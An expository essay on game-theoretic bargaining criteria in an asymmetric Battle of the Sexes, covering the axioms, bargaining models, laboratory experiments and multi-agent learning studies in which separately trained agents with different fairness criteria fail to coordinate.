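The first two rows come from solving for the mixed equilibrium at payoffs of 3 and 1. In those games, whoever gives way first can't expect to get the favour back in full, so both insist more than half the time. Players who have a coin and expect to meet often can toss it once to decide who goes first, then alternate.

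## Asymmetric bargaining: the criteria choose different outcomes

In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, the players get (4, 1) if they meet at Bach and (2, 2) if they meet at Stravinsky. Suppose a shared signal sends both to Bach with probability q and to Stravinsky otherwise. Player 1's expected payoff is then 2 + 2q and player 2's is 2 − q, so raising q gives player 1 two units for each unit player 2 loses. The four criteria do not all select the same q, because they trade off player 1's gain against player 2's loss differently.

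| Criterion | Score of the lottery | Best chance of Bach | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4 + q | 100% | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | 2 − q | 0% | 2, 2 |
| Nash | (2 + 2q) × (2 − q) | 50% | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the smaller of (2 + 2q)/4 and (2 − q)/2 | 50% | 3, 1.5 |

Player 2 never gets more than player 1 in this game, so the egalitarian score is player 2's payoff. The Nash product is 4 at either concert and 4.5 when a fair coin chooses between them. The coin also gives each player three quarters of their best possible payoff (4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2).

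The last two criteria agree because neither depends on each player's payoff units. Doubling player 2's payoffs makes the two matches mirror images, so both criteria select equal payoffs of 3. Converting player 2's payoff back to its original units gives (3, 1.5).

Without a shared signal, neither criterion selects one concert over the other. The Nash product is 4 at both concerts, and at each concert one player gets only half of their best possible payoff. Risk dominance also ties. A player who switches concerts alone loses their whole payoff, so the product of the losses is 4 in both cases (4 × 1 and 2 × 2).

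### A third concert separates all four criteria

Suppose the players can also meet at a Mozart concert, which is worth 3.2 to player 1 and 1.5 to player 2.

| Criterion | Choice | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Nash | Mozart | 3.2, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Mozart with probability 10/11, otherwise Stravinsky | 3.09, 1.55 |

Mozart's product is 4.8, and mixing in a little of either other concert lowers it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion requires player 1 to get twice as much as player 2, because player 1's best possible payoff is twice player 2's. Mozart gives player 1 slightly more than that, so meeting the criterion requires adding a small chance of Stravinsky.

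The fair coin between Bach and Stravinsky is now a poor choice by any of these standards. It gives player 2 the same 1.5 as Mozart but gives player 1 only 3. If Mozart were worth (3.3, 1.6), both players would do better with it than with the coin.

More criteria would produce more answers, even with only Bach and Stravinsky available. Maximizing the sum of the square roots of the payoffs selects Bach, which scores 3 against 2.83 for Stravinsky. Minimizing 1/v₁ + 1/v₂, which puts more weight on low payoffs than the Nash product does, selects Bach with a probability of about 24%. Every lottery over the two concerts is best under some impartial criterion in the range from utilitarian to egalitarian. Impartiality therefore rules out none of these lotteries, whereas in Battle of the Sexes impartiality and a mild preference for averages together supported the coin.

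### The axioms behind the answers

Theorists usually defend a criterion by listing properties, or axioms, that a good rule should have and proving that only one rule has them all. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, state Nash's four axioms formally. Two are the conditions that selected the fair coin in Battle of the Sexes, Pareto optimality and symmetry. The other two are:

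- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of a player's payoffs does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the players would choose an agreement from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it and has the same disagreement point.

These axioms lead to Mozart in three steps. First, scale invariance lets us divide player 1's payoffs by 3.2 and player 2's by 1.5. Mozart becomes (1, 1), Bach becomes (1.25, 0.67) and Stravinsky becomes (0.63, 1.33), so no lottery over them gives a total above 2. Second, if the players could divide up to 2 units in any way, the problem would be symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (1, 1). Third, we remove the divisions that no lottery over the concerts can produce. Since (1, 1) is still available, independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the players to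 keep it.

Dropping any of Nash's axioms admits solutions that the axiom ruled out. Without Pareto optimality, the rule "never agree" satisfies the other three axioms. Without symmetry, maximizing any weighted product v₁ʷ × v₂¹⁻ʷ satisfies the remaining axioms, as in the symmetric game. With two concerts, the product is largest when the probability of Bach is 3w − 1, for w between 1/3 and 2/3, so each lottery again maximizes the product for some weight.

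The utilitarian and egalitarian criteria violate the **scale invariance** axiom. Suppose we triple player 2's payoffs, so that Bach gives (4, 3) and Stravinsky gives (2, 6). Neither player's preferences have changed, but Stravinsky now has the larger sum, 8 versus 7, so the utilitarian criterion switches to it. The egalitarian criterion switches to a lottery with an 80% chance of Bach, which gives both players 3.6. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky criteria still select the fair coin.

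A utilitarian can reply that the tripling describes a different situation, in which player 2 benefits three times as much. That reply requires a measure of benefit that preferences over gambles don't provide. But a scale-invariant rule must ignore such a difference even when everyone knows about it. Crawford (2013) remarks in the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* that scale invariance makes it impossible to express how one person's gain compares with another's, and that rationality does not require the axiom.

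The Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the players may not use any lottery that gives player 1 more than 3. The fair coin gives exactly 3, so it remains available, but player 1's best possible payoff falls from 4 to 3. Equal fractions then require a 2/7 chance of Bach, which gives (2.57, 1.71). Player 1 loses 0.43 because of a ban on outcomes that the criterion would not have selected. The Nash criterion still selects the coin. Someone who thinks that a person's best possible payoff affects what they can reasonably claim may not regard the banned outcomes as irrelevant.

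Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with **monotonicity**. If new options improve what player 2 can get at each payoff for player 1, without raising player 1's best possible payoff, player 2 should not end up with less. The Nash criterion can violate monotonicity. If Mozart is worth (3.5, 1.4), the Nash criterion selects it, with a product of 4.9. Player 2 then gets 1.4, down from the 1.5 the coin gave before Mozart was available. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion, both players gain from the new option and get (3.11, 1.56).

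A stronger version requires that improving the options never hurt anyone. Stastny and colleagues use a definition of this kind and list the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky criteria as satisfying both it and Pareto optimality, but no rule can satisfy both in general. If only Bach gives nonzero payoffs, a Pareto-optimal rule selects (4, 1), and if only Stravinsky does, it selects (2, 2). When both are available, the strong version requires at least 4 for player 1 and at least 2 for player 2, which no lottery provides.

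The Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion fails the strong test when an improvement raises one player's best possible payoff. For example, if Bach gives player 1 a payoff of 6 instead of 4, player 2's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.43. An egalitarian rule can pass only by requiring exactly equal gains, even when that is wasteful. If only Bach were available, the rule would give the players (1, 1), wasting 3 of player 1's units. But the strong test explains why the egalitarian rule chooses Stravinsky. Stravinsky alone gives (2, 2), adding Bach must not hurt player 2, and only Stravinsky gives player 2 as much as 2.

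The utilitarian criterion fails both versions. If Stravinsky's payoffs rise from (2, 2) to (3.5, 2), their sum exceeds Bach's, so the criterion switches to Stravinsky and player 1's payoff drops from 4 to 3.5. The best argument for the criterion applies before the players know their roles. If they must choose a rule before a coin toss decides who gets player 1's payoffs, the utilitarian rule gives each an average of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, the Nash rule 2.25 and the egalitarian rule 2, so both prefer the utilitarian rule. The argument depends on equal chances of either role, so a person who has always been player 2 can object that no coin was tossed.

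### How much the criteria rule out

Criteria that disagree about the best outcome may still agree about which outcomes are bad. Stastny and colleagues' example has matches with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11).

| | 15, 10 | 1, 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 25 | 12 |
| Smaller payoff | 10 | 1 |
| Product | 150 | 11 |
| Smaller fraction of best possible payoff | 0.91 | 0.07 |

All four criteria rank the first match well above the second, but two of them give the second match some weight when lotteries are allowed. The egalitarian criterion selects it with probability 1/3, because both players then expect 10.33. Compared with the first match, player 2 gains 0.33 and player 1 loses 4.67. The Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion gives the second match a weight of about 9%, for expected payoffs of (13.76, 10.09). The utilitarian and Nash criteria always choose the first match.

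Impartiality limits the probability of the second match to 1/3, which is its probability in the egalitarian lottery. Above 1/3, player 1 gets less than 10.33 and player 2 gets between 10.33 and 11. If those two payoffs are swapped, some lottery with a lower probability of the second match gives both players more than the swapped payoffs. For example, an even chance of the two matches gives (8, 10.5), which becomes (10.5, 8) when swapped, and the first match gives both players more than that. An impartial criterion whose score rises when both players gain therefore cannot select any lottery above the limit.

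So the criteria rule out the demand that the players always meet at player 2's favourite, but they don't settle on a single outcome. They also rule out a fair coin, although someone could describe it as giving each player an equal chance. In the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), the same test rules out nothing, because player 2 never gets more than player 1 and no lottery beats any outcome after its payoffs are swapped.

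### What happens if they don't agree

The calculations so far use (0, 0) as the disagreement point, since those are the payoffs when the players go to different concerts. But each player can guarantee a higher average payoff by mixing. Player 1 can guarantee 4/3 by going to Bach a third of the time, and player 2 can guarantee 2/3 by going to Bach two thirds of the time. These are also the expected payoffs in the mixed equilibrium. One of the players might also have another option for the evening, such as a cinema ticket worth 1. The table shows the probability of Bach that each criterion selects for each disagreement point.

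| Disagreement point | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 4/3, 2/3 | 100% | 22% | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 100% | 33% | 75% | 57% |
| 0, 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The Nash lottery changes from an even chance to always Stravinsky if player 2 has the ticket, and to a 75% chance of Bach if player 1 has it. In the second row, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky choices stay the same only because the payoffs there are in the same 2 to 1 proportion as the players' best payoffs. The utilitarian choice is the same in every row, and in the last row it gives player 2 no gain from agreeing.

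Two players can therefore share a criterion and still aim at different outcomes if they have different views of what would happen without an agreement. In Battle of the Sexes, this difference did not matter as long as both players' fallback payoffs were equal, but here it can matter even then.

The fair coin is also no longer special. For two matches, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky criteria both select it only if some change of units makes the payoffs symmetric, which requires each player's payoff from their favourite match to be the same multiple of their payoff from the other match. The concerts satisfy this, because 4 is twice 2 and 2 is twice 1. If Bach were worth 5 to player 1 instead of 4, the Nash criterion would select Bach with probability 2/3 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion with probability 6/11, while the other two criteria would still choose one concert for certain. The players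 might then settle on an even chance because it is simple, but none of the four criteria would support it.

### Bargaining without a principle of fairness

Some economists have tried to predict the agreement from self-interest alone. If they succeeded, players could follow the prediction without debating which axioms are fair.

Zeuthen's 1930 model of concessions was an early attempt, and in 1953 Nash proposed another, which economists now call the Nash demand game. Both players simultaneously state the payoff they want. If some available lottery gives both players what they asked for, they get those payoffs, and otherwise they get nothing. In the concert game, the best lotteries satisfy v₁ + 2v₂ = 6, so demands of 3 and 1.5 are compatible, as are demands of 3.8 and 1.1. Both pairs are equilibria, because a player who asks for less gets less and a player who asks for more gets nothing. The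 demand game therefore has multiple equilibria, as the original problem does.

Nash then supposed that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Let P be the probability that demands x and y are compatible, and suppose it falls as x + 2y rises past 6. Player 1 maximizes x × P, and player 2 maximizes y × P. If either player asks for a little more, the gain is P per unit. Player 1's loss is x times the fall in P. Player 2's loss is 2y times the same fall, because each extra unit of player 2's demand raises x + 2y by two units. At the best demands, each player's gain equals the loss, so x = 2y. As the uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach (3, 1.5), which is the Nash criterion's choice.

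Rubinstein's model, in which the players take turns making offers, leads to the same outcome. If each rejection multiplies later payoffs by d, player 1 proposes a lottery worth 6/(1 + d) to player 1, which is 3.16 when d is 0.9 and 3.02 when d is 0.99. Player 1's proposal gives player 2 d times what player 2's own proposal would, and player 2's proposal gives player 1 d times what player 1's would, so the product of the two players' payoffs is the same in both proposals. As d approaches 1, the proposals converge while their products stay equal, and they can only meet where the product is largest. Crawford calls the agreement between the two theories a remarkable coincidence.

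The result depends on equal patience, as it did in the symmetric game. If each round of delay reduces player 1's payoff by 1% and player 2's by 1.5%, player 1's first offer is a lottery with an 81% chance of Bach. If there is only one offer and no counteroffer, the proposer gets their favourite concert. Proposers are much less demanding in the corresponding experiment, the ultimatum game. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, report that average offers are usually 40% to 50% of the money and that responders often reject offers below 20%.

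These models also help clarify what the disagreement point should represent. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky argued in 1986 that it should be what players get while they are still bargaining, or after talks break down by accident, rather than what a player could get by walking out. When the players are patient, player 1 expects about 3 from bargaining, so a threat to leave and use a cinema ticket worth 1 is not credible and should not change the agreement. In the table above, however, the ticket gives its owner a better lottery under the Nash criterion. The ticket would matter if player 1 could enjoy it while the talks went on.

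### Conventions that survive mistakes

H. Peyton Young replaced the clever bargainers with two groups of people whose members meet in pairs, look at a sample of recent deals, and choose the best response to them. Occasionally someone makes a mistake. In the long run, the population spends most of its time at the convention that is hardest for mistakes to upset.

In Young's 1993 model, pairs play the demand game, and small mistakes can overturn a convention. Suppose the convention gives (x, y), and some members of group 2 start asking for 0.01 more. A member of group 1 can give up 0.02 to be sure of a deal, and does so if the share of partners asking for more is above 0.02/x. If members of group 1 ask for 0.02 more, a member of group 2 gives up 0.01 once their share is above 0.01/y. The convention is hardest to overturn when these two thresholds are equal, so x = 2y, and the population again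 settles near the Nash criterion's choice. This assumes that the groups are equally well informed. If one group has larger samples, it does better.

In his 1998 model, the two sides must name exactly the same contract or get nothing, as in the concert game. A small change in demand now fails just as a large one does, so the mistakes that most easily upset a convention are those that name one side's favourite contract. Suppose the convention gives player 1's group x and player 2's group y, and their favourite contracts would give them 4 and 2 respectively. Player 1's group switches once the share of partners who name its favourite exceeds x/(x + 4). For player 2's group the threshold is y/(y + 2). The hardest convention to upset is the one whose lower threshold is highest. It makes the smaller of x/4 and y/2 as large as possible, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion.

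When Bach and Stravinsky are the only options, mistakes upset either convention once their share reaches 1/3, so the model doesn't favour one over the other. When Mozart is added, it becomes the most durable convention, with a threshold of 43%. If groups could also adopt lotteries as contracts, the 1993 model would favour (3.2, 1.5) and the 1998 model about (3.09, 1.55).

Neither model uses an axiom of fairness, yet they lead to different criteria because their rules for reaching a deal differ. One allows nearly compatible demands and the other requires an exact match. We therefore can't use evolution to choose between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky criteria unless we know how deals form. Both models also describe large groups over long periods, so they have little bearing on two strangers who meet once.

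### Asking what the players would have agreed

Players who can't negotiate might work out what they would agree to if they could. Philosophers and legal theorists have long used such hypothetical bargains to justify arrangements. Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed in 2014 that people actually reason this way, and called this virtual bargaining. Each person looks for the agreement with the largest Nash product and then does their part. With three concerts, both players would go to Mozart. With two, the products tie, and the method doesn't select one unless the players share a signal.

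In *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games*, a work in progress, Radzvilas (2016) objects that the method needs a single disagreement point, but in a game with several equilibria, any of them might be what happens if the imagined talks fail. If the players expect to end up at Bach, player 1 would accept nothing less than 4, so they would settle on Bach. If they expect Stravinsky, player 2 would accept nothing less than 2, so they would settle on Stravinsky. The players therefore can't choose a disagreement point without first choosing an equilibrium, which is the problem the bargaining was meant to solve.

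The payoffs (0, 0) are a reasonable disagreement point for the concerts, where every mismatch gives them, but not for games in which mismatches give different payoffs. Radzvilas proposes a method that compares how the players rank the outcomes and needs no disagreement point. In one of the games used to motivate it, the matches give (6, 3), (3, 6) and (5, 5), and the intuitive choice is (5, 5).

### Equal chances or equal money

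In the simplest experiments where people can talk as they bargain, the results favour equal money. Roth and Malouf describe a 1975 experiment by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen in which pairs of students sat at a table and divided money or chips. When they divided a dollar, all ten pairs split it equally. When one player could get no more than 60 cents, all ten pairs still split it equally, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion, that player would have received 37.5 cents.

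In the third version, pairs divided 60 chips worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. Under the Nash criterion, each player gets 30 chips if money measures payoff. Under the utilitarian criterion, the second player gets all 60. All ten pairs chose the egalitarian division, with 40 chips for the first player and 20 for the second, so that each got 40 cents.

Money may not measure payoff, however, because people differ in their attitude to risk. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided this problem in 1979 by having players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a player a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and a player who didn't win got nothing. With only two possible results, a player's payoff is their chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. Applied to these chances, the Nash, egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky criteria all select 50 tickets each, regardless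 of the size of the prizes.

Players knew either only their own prize or both prizes. The table shows how many more tickets, on average, player 1 got than player 2.

| Prizes | Limit on player 2's tickets | Both know both prizes | Each knows only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | none | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

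Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. When both knew that player 2's prize was three times as large, player 1 got about 67 tickets and player 2 got 33. Equal expected money would have required 75 and 25. Agreements clustered around two customs, equal tickets and equal expected money, so the average fell between them. The sample was small, with eleven pairs in one condition and eight in the other, but later experiments found the same pattern.

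Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested whose information mattered. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and the experimenters varied which of them knew both prizes and whether they knew what the other had been told. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that a second cluster of agreements, at 20 tickets for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player, appeared only when the $5 player knew both prizes. When only the $20 player knew both, agreements stayed around 50 tickets each.

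Players with the small prize thus proposed equal money payoffs when this helped them and they knew enough to do so. They didn't gain from it overall. When the experimenters had not told the players what their partners knew, more frequent disagreements offset the better terms. Disagreements were most common, at 33%, when the $5 player knew both prizes but the $20 player did not, and the $5 player was unaware of the $20 player's ignorance. The $20 player then sincerely doubted that the other prize was so small, and the $5 player could not tell this doubt from a bargaining tactic.

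Another experiment replaced the money prizes with chips that players could later exchange for money in private. When players knew each other's chip prizes but not what the chips were worth, agreements stayed close to 50 tickets each. In theory, the chips should have had the same effect as money, because they gave players the same moves and payoffs. Crawford suggests that people have a shared ranking of equal divisions, with equal money first, equal tickets second and equal chips last, and choose the highest-ranked one that their common knowledge allows. On this account, fairness is a way for people to coordinate as well as a goal.

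Conventions can also be taught. *Focal points and bargaining* (1993) describes an experiment in which players were trained to use one of four bargaining solutions in Nash's demand game and then played for a long time. Isoni and colleagues cite it as evidence that an equilibrium induced by experimenters can have lasting effects.

### How people trade equality against the total

In a typical bargaining experiment, players divide a fixed sum of money, so the equal division has the same total as any other. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, made people choose between equality and a larger total. They had 112 people at the University of East Anglia play 22 games with changing partners. In each game, a pair had two minutes to chat and agree on one of two or three contracts, each giving a number of points to each player. Pairs who didn't agree got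 nothing.

Six of the games offered an equal contract and one that paid (40, 120). The third column shows which contract has the larger Nash product. When there are only two contracts, the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion always selects the contract with the larger Nash product.

| Equal contract | Larger sum | Larger product | Larger minimum | Agreed on equal | Agreed on unequal | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
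| 80, 80 | tie | equal | equal | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| 70, 70 | unequal | equal | equal | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 60, 60 | unequal | unequal | equal | 64% | 30% | 5% |
| 50, 50 | unequal | unequal | equal | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| 40, 40 | unequal | unequal | tie | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| 30, 30 | unequal | unequal | unequal | 0% | 100% | 0% |

No criterion fits every row. Almost everyone passed up the larger sum at 70 points each, but most pairs passed up the larger minimum at 50 each. The switch came between 60 and 50, later than the Nash product predicts and earlier than the egalitarian criterion does. It was gradual, whereas a single rule with money as payoff would have produced a sudden jump. Galeotti and colleagues concluded that some people care about equality and others about the total.

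Raising the favoured player's payoff made the unequal contract more popular. When the alternative was 50 each, 36% of pairs agreed on (40, 70), 59% on (40, 120) and 61% on (40, 240). The disadvantaged player gave up only 10 points in each case. People may favour equality more when they cannot communicate. Isoni and colleagues report a study in which players chose between (7, 6) and (6, 6) without communicating. The first contract is better for one player and no worse for the other, but 40% of players in each role chose (6, 6).

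The experiment also tested independence of irrelevant alternatives in a way that Nydegger and Owen's did not, because the equal split in their experiment also had the largest total. Galeotti and colleagues compared each two-contract game with a version that added the mirror image of the unequal contract. In the game where the equal contract gave each player 50 points, adding (120, 40) raised the share of equal agreements from 32% to 46%. Across all the games, the share rose from 35% to 40%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Galeotti and colleagues attribute the increase to the equal contract looking like a compromise when each of the other two favours a different player.

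This counts against the Nash criterion and for the Kalai-Smorodinsky one, at least in direction. With two contracts, player 1 can get at most 50, and the unequal contract gives player 1 80% of that. When the mirror image is also available, player 1 can get up to 120, so the unequal contract gives player 1 only a third of the maximum, while the equal contract gives each player 42% of their maximum.

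Pairs used games of chance mainly when the contracts mirrored each other. In about 25% of the games with two mirrored contracts, they played rock-paper-scissors over chat to choose one, and they almost always followed the result, although it wasn't binding. Pairs did this in only 1.9% of the games with one unequal contract. When the contracts were (60, 60) and (40, 120), 30% of the conversations reached a standoff over which to choose, and no pair settled it with a game of chance.

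## When players use different criteria

Suppose two companies each build a software agent, and the agents play the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes once, where coordinating on Bach gives payoffs of (4, 1) and coordinating on Stravinsky gives (2, 2). Player 1's agent is utilitarian and chooses Bach, while player 2's is egalitarian and chooses Stravinsky. Both get nothing, even though each company chose an impartial criterion and each agent applied its criterion correctly.

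The agents can miss each other even if neither company is selfish. If the companies had chosen the opposite criteria, player 1's agent would have gone to Stravinsky and player 2's to Bach, each to the concert the other prefers.

### Choosing a criterion is the same game

The companies could try to settle on a criterion beforehand. If the utilitarian and egalitarian criteria are the only candidates, agreeing on the first gives (4, 1), agreeing on the second gives (2, 2), and disagreeing gives nothing, which is the payoff table they started with. Adding the Nash criterion, which here means following a shared fair coin toss, makes the table larger, but the companies still have to coordinate on one criterion.

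| Player 1's criterion | Player 2 utilitarian | Player 2 Nash | Player 2 egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4, 1 | 2, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Nash | 2, 0.5 | 3, 1.5 | 1, 1 |
| Egalitarian | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The three agreements on the diagonal are all equilibria, and the companies rank them in opposite orders. The criteria can't settle which agreement to choose either, because each one is best by its own measure. The sum of payoffs is highest if both companies are utilitarian, the smaller payoff is highest if both are egalitarian, and the product of payoffs is highest if both use Nash's criterion.

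A company that has to guess the other's criterion has no selfish reason to use the Nash criterion, even though it looks like a natural compromise. Suppose each company thinks the other is utilitarian with probability p and egalitarian otherwise. Player 1's company expects 4p from the utilitarian criterion and 2(1 − p) from the egalitarian one, so it prefers the utilitarian criterion if p is above 1/3. Player 2's company expects p and 2(1 − p), so it prefers the egalitarian criterion if p is below 2/3. The coin gives each company the average of its two expected payoffs, which is never better than the larger one. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, each company picks the criterion that favours it and can publicly defend that choice as a principle of fairness.

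Sincere companies can also fail to coordinate. Let p be the probability each player assigns to the other going to Bach. A utilitarian who cares only about the total payoff expects 5p from Bach and 4(1 − p) from Stravinsky, and so goes to Bach if p is above 4/9. An egalitarian who cares only about the smaller payoff goes to Stravinsky if p is below 2/3. If both think p is 1/2, they go to different concerts.

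*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, a 2020 essay, applied this reasoning to AI developers. Two teams might each train a population of agents until the agents treat one another fairly, but the two populations could still clash when they met, and testing each population by itself would not reveal the conflict. The essay's example is a repeated, asymmetric version of Chicken. If the players alternate between the two unequal outcomes, player 1 averages 1.75 and player 2 averages 0.5. To get equal averages, they must play one outcome twelve times for every seven times they play the other.

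Engineers can avoid this problem by giving both agents the same criterion. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) does this in its study of two agents who can help each other along their routes. The agents' joint strategy may depend on which of the four criteria they use, but their decisions always match because they use the same one. Companies that never talk to each other can't rely on sharing a criterion.

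### What separately trained agents do

Stastny and colleagues tested the argument with agents that learn by trial and error. They trained agents in pairs, then compared how well each agent did with its training partner (self-play) and with agents from other training runs (cross-play). Cross-play represents the case where companies build their systems separately.

The experiments used four games, each lasting many rounds.

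| Game | What the players do | Several rival good outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate or defect | No |
| Coin Game | Collect coins on a grid, gaining 1 for any coin and losing 2 when the other takes a coin of one's own colour | No |
| Asymmetric Battle of the Sexes | Choose between the (4, 1) and (2, 2) concerts | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Collect a shared coin together, or take a coin that only one of them can use | Yes |

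In the last game, the players earn the largest total by always collecting the shared coin together, but one of them benefits more from it. Under a criterion that also includes equality, the other player can therefore sometimes take the private coin.

Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods. LOLA takes account of how the opponent learns and has no explicit criterion. The other method is a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017. During training, an agent using this method learns one way of playing that maximizes a given welfare function and another that minimizes the opponent's payoff. It then plays the first and switches to the second for a while if it detects defection.

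Each tit-for-tat agent's welfare function was either the utilitarian sum or that sum minus a penalty proportional to the gap between the players' recent rewards. With a weight of β on the gap, the second function scores a single round at the Bach concert as 5 − 3β and one at the Stravinsky concert as 4, so it favours Stravinsky if β is above 1/3.

Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents by both criteria, because using only one would have counted agents that followed the other as failures. For each criterion, they calculated what fraction of the way the pair had got from complete failure to the best possible result, and they kept the higher fraction. Pairs that always meet at Bach score 1 because that is the best result for a utilitarian, and pairs that always meet at Stravinsky score 1 by the other criterion. Pairs that always miss each other score 0.

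In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents typically cooperated even with partners from other training runs. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners that used the same criterion, and much worse with partners that used a different one. In the concert game, LOLA agents did worse with unfamiliar partners because some pairs had learned to meet at one concert and some at the other, so agents from different pairs often missed each other.

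In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, tit-for-tat agents from separate runs scored 0.82 when both were utilitarian and 0.95 when both were inequality-averse. When one was utilitarian and the other inequality-averse, they scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which criterion.

This is probably because only the disadvantaged player has a use for the private coin. Suppose that player is inequality-averse and takes the coin as fair compensation. A utilitarian partner treats this as defection and punishes it. If the disadvantaged player is instead the utilitarian, they leave the coin alone and their inequality-averse partner has nothing to punish. Generosity therefore prevents conflict here, whereas two generous players in the concert example still end up at different concerts.

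The punishment in the bargaining Coin Game is a mistake, but in the concert game the tit-for-tat agents fail to react when they should. Neither player gains from a mismatch, so the agents don't treat it as defection and keep going to different concerts.

The evidence is strongest for the tit-for-tat agents. Nearly all LOLA agents in the bargaining Coin Game learned something close to the egalitarian outcome. The researchers labelled the ones slightly nearer to the largest total "utilitarian", and mixing the two groups caused little extra failure. They also discarded some runs, including those in which tit-for-tat agents trained as utilitarians in the concert game learned to meet at Stravinsky. Sorting the agents this way was reasonable for studying a clash between criteria, but the experiments therefore don't show how often clashes would arise without it.

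Newer experiments with language models vary how fair or aggressive an agent is more than which idea of fairness it follows. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports 1,080 negotiations between driving agents, of which 750 ended in agreement. Agents generally agreed more often under fairness-oriented objectives than when both were aggressive. Conflict escalated in every failed negotiation and in 2.7% of the successful ones. In successful negotiations, an agent was more likely to lower its bid after the other had pushed, even if they kept arguing.

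### Agents that can switch criteria

Stastny and colleagues proposed giving each agent a set of acceptable criteria instead of one. The agent then follows a procedure:

- It picks a criterion from its set, at random or in order of preference, and plays accordingly.
- If the other agent seems to be following a different criterion, it draws again from its own set.
- If the other agent is defecting, it punishes, as an ordinary tit-for-tat agent would.

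Checking for a difference of criteria before punishing keeps the agent from mistaking an honest disagreement for cheating.

Suppose two such agents at the concerts accept both criteria, choose between them with equal probability, and notice every mismatch at once. They have a 1/2 chance of meeting in each round, so they lose one round on average. The same is true if only one of them can switch. With n criteria that all recommend different outcomes, two agents who both choose at random lose n − 1 rounds on average, so a long list of criteria delays coordination. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the criteria that the other agent is likely to have.

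The random draw is essential because if each agent responded to a mismatch by adopting the other's criterion, a utilitarian and an egalitarian would swap criteria in every round and never agree on one.

In the concert experiments, coordination failed only when the agents had no criterion in common. Being able to use more than one criterion also helped in the bargaining Coin Game. The table shows the scores for agents with different criteria and for pairs in which one or both agents could use either criterion.

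| First agent / second agent | Neither can switch | First can switch | Second can switch | Both can switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian / inequality-averse | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Inequality-averse / utilitarian | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

One flexible agent was enough to recover most of the lost score in the pairing that had scored 0.12. In the other pairing, which already worked well, flexibility made little difference and in one case lowered the score slightly.

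The procedure still needs some common ground, because two agents can have different rules for switching just as they can have different criteria. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that one can define norms about norms without limit. In the experiments, the tit-for-tat agents also knew each other's rewards both during and after training, and someone had written down the possible criteria in advance. Outside the laboratory, people often have reasons to misreport what they want.

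Agents can also disagree about facts. Suppose the target of a threat loses 10 by giving in and 100 if the threat is carried out, so it gives in only if it thinks the threat is at least 10% likely to be real. If the threatener has committed itself because it believes the target puts the chance at 20%, but the target puts it at 5%, the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and both lose. A shared criterion doesn't solve this problem, which the 2020 essay calls the prior selection problem.

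### What flexibility costs

A flexible agent that meets one accepting only the egalitarian criterion will keep redrawing until it adopts that criterion too. Stastny and colleagues call the result a trade-off between robustness and exploitability. Suppose each company in the repeated concert game must decide whether to build a flexible agent or one that insists on its favourite criterion. The table gives the average payoffs per round, ignoring the few rounds that agents lose while they adjust.

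| | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky | Player 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a form of Chicken, because each company does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. In the mixed equilibrium, each company insists with probability 1/3, so both insist one time in nine. Their expected payoffs are 2.67 and 1.33, twice what they get in the mixed equilibrium of the concert game, so being able to switch reduces the losses from the conflict but doesn't end it.

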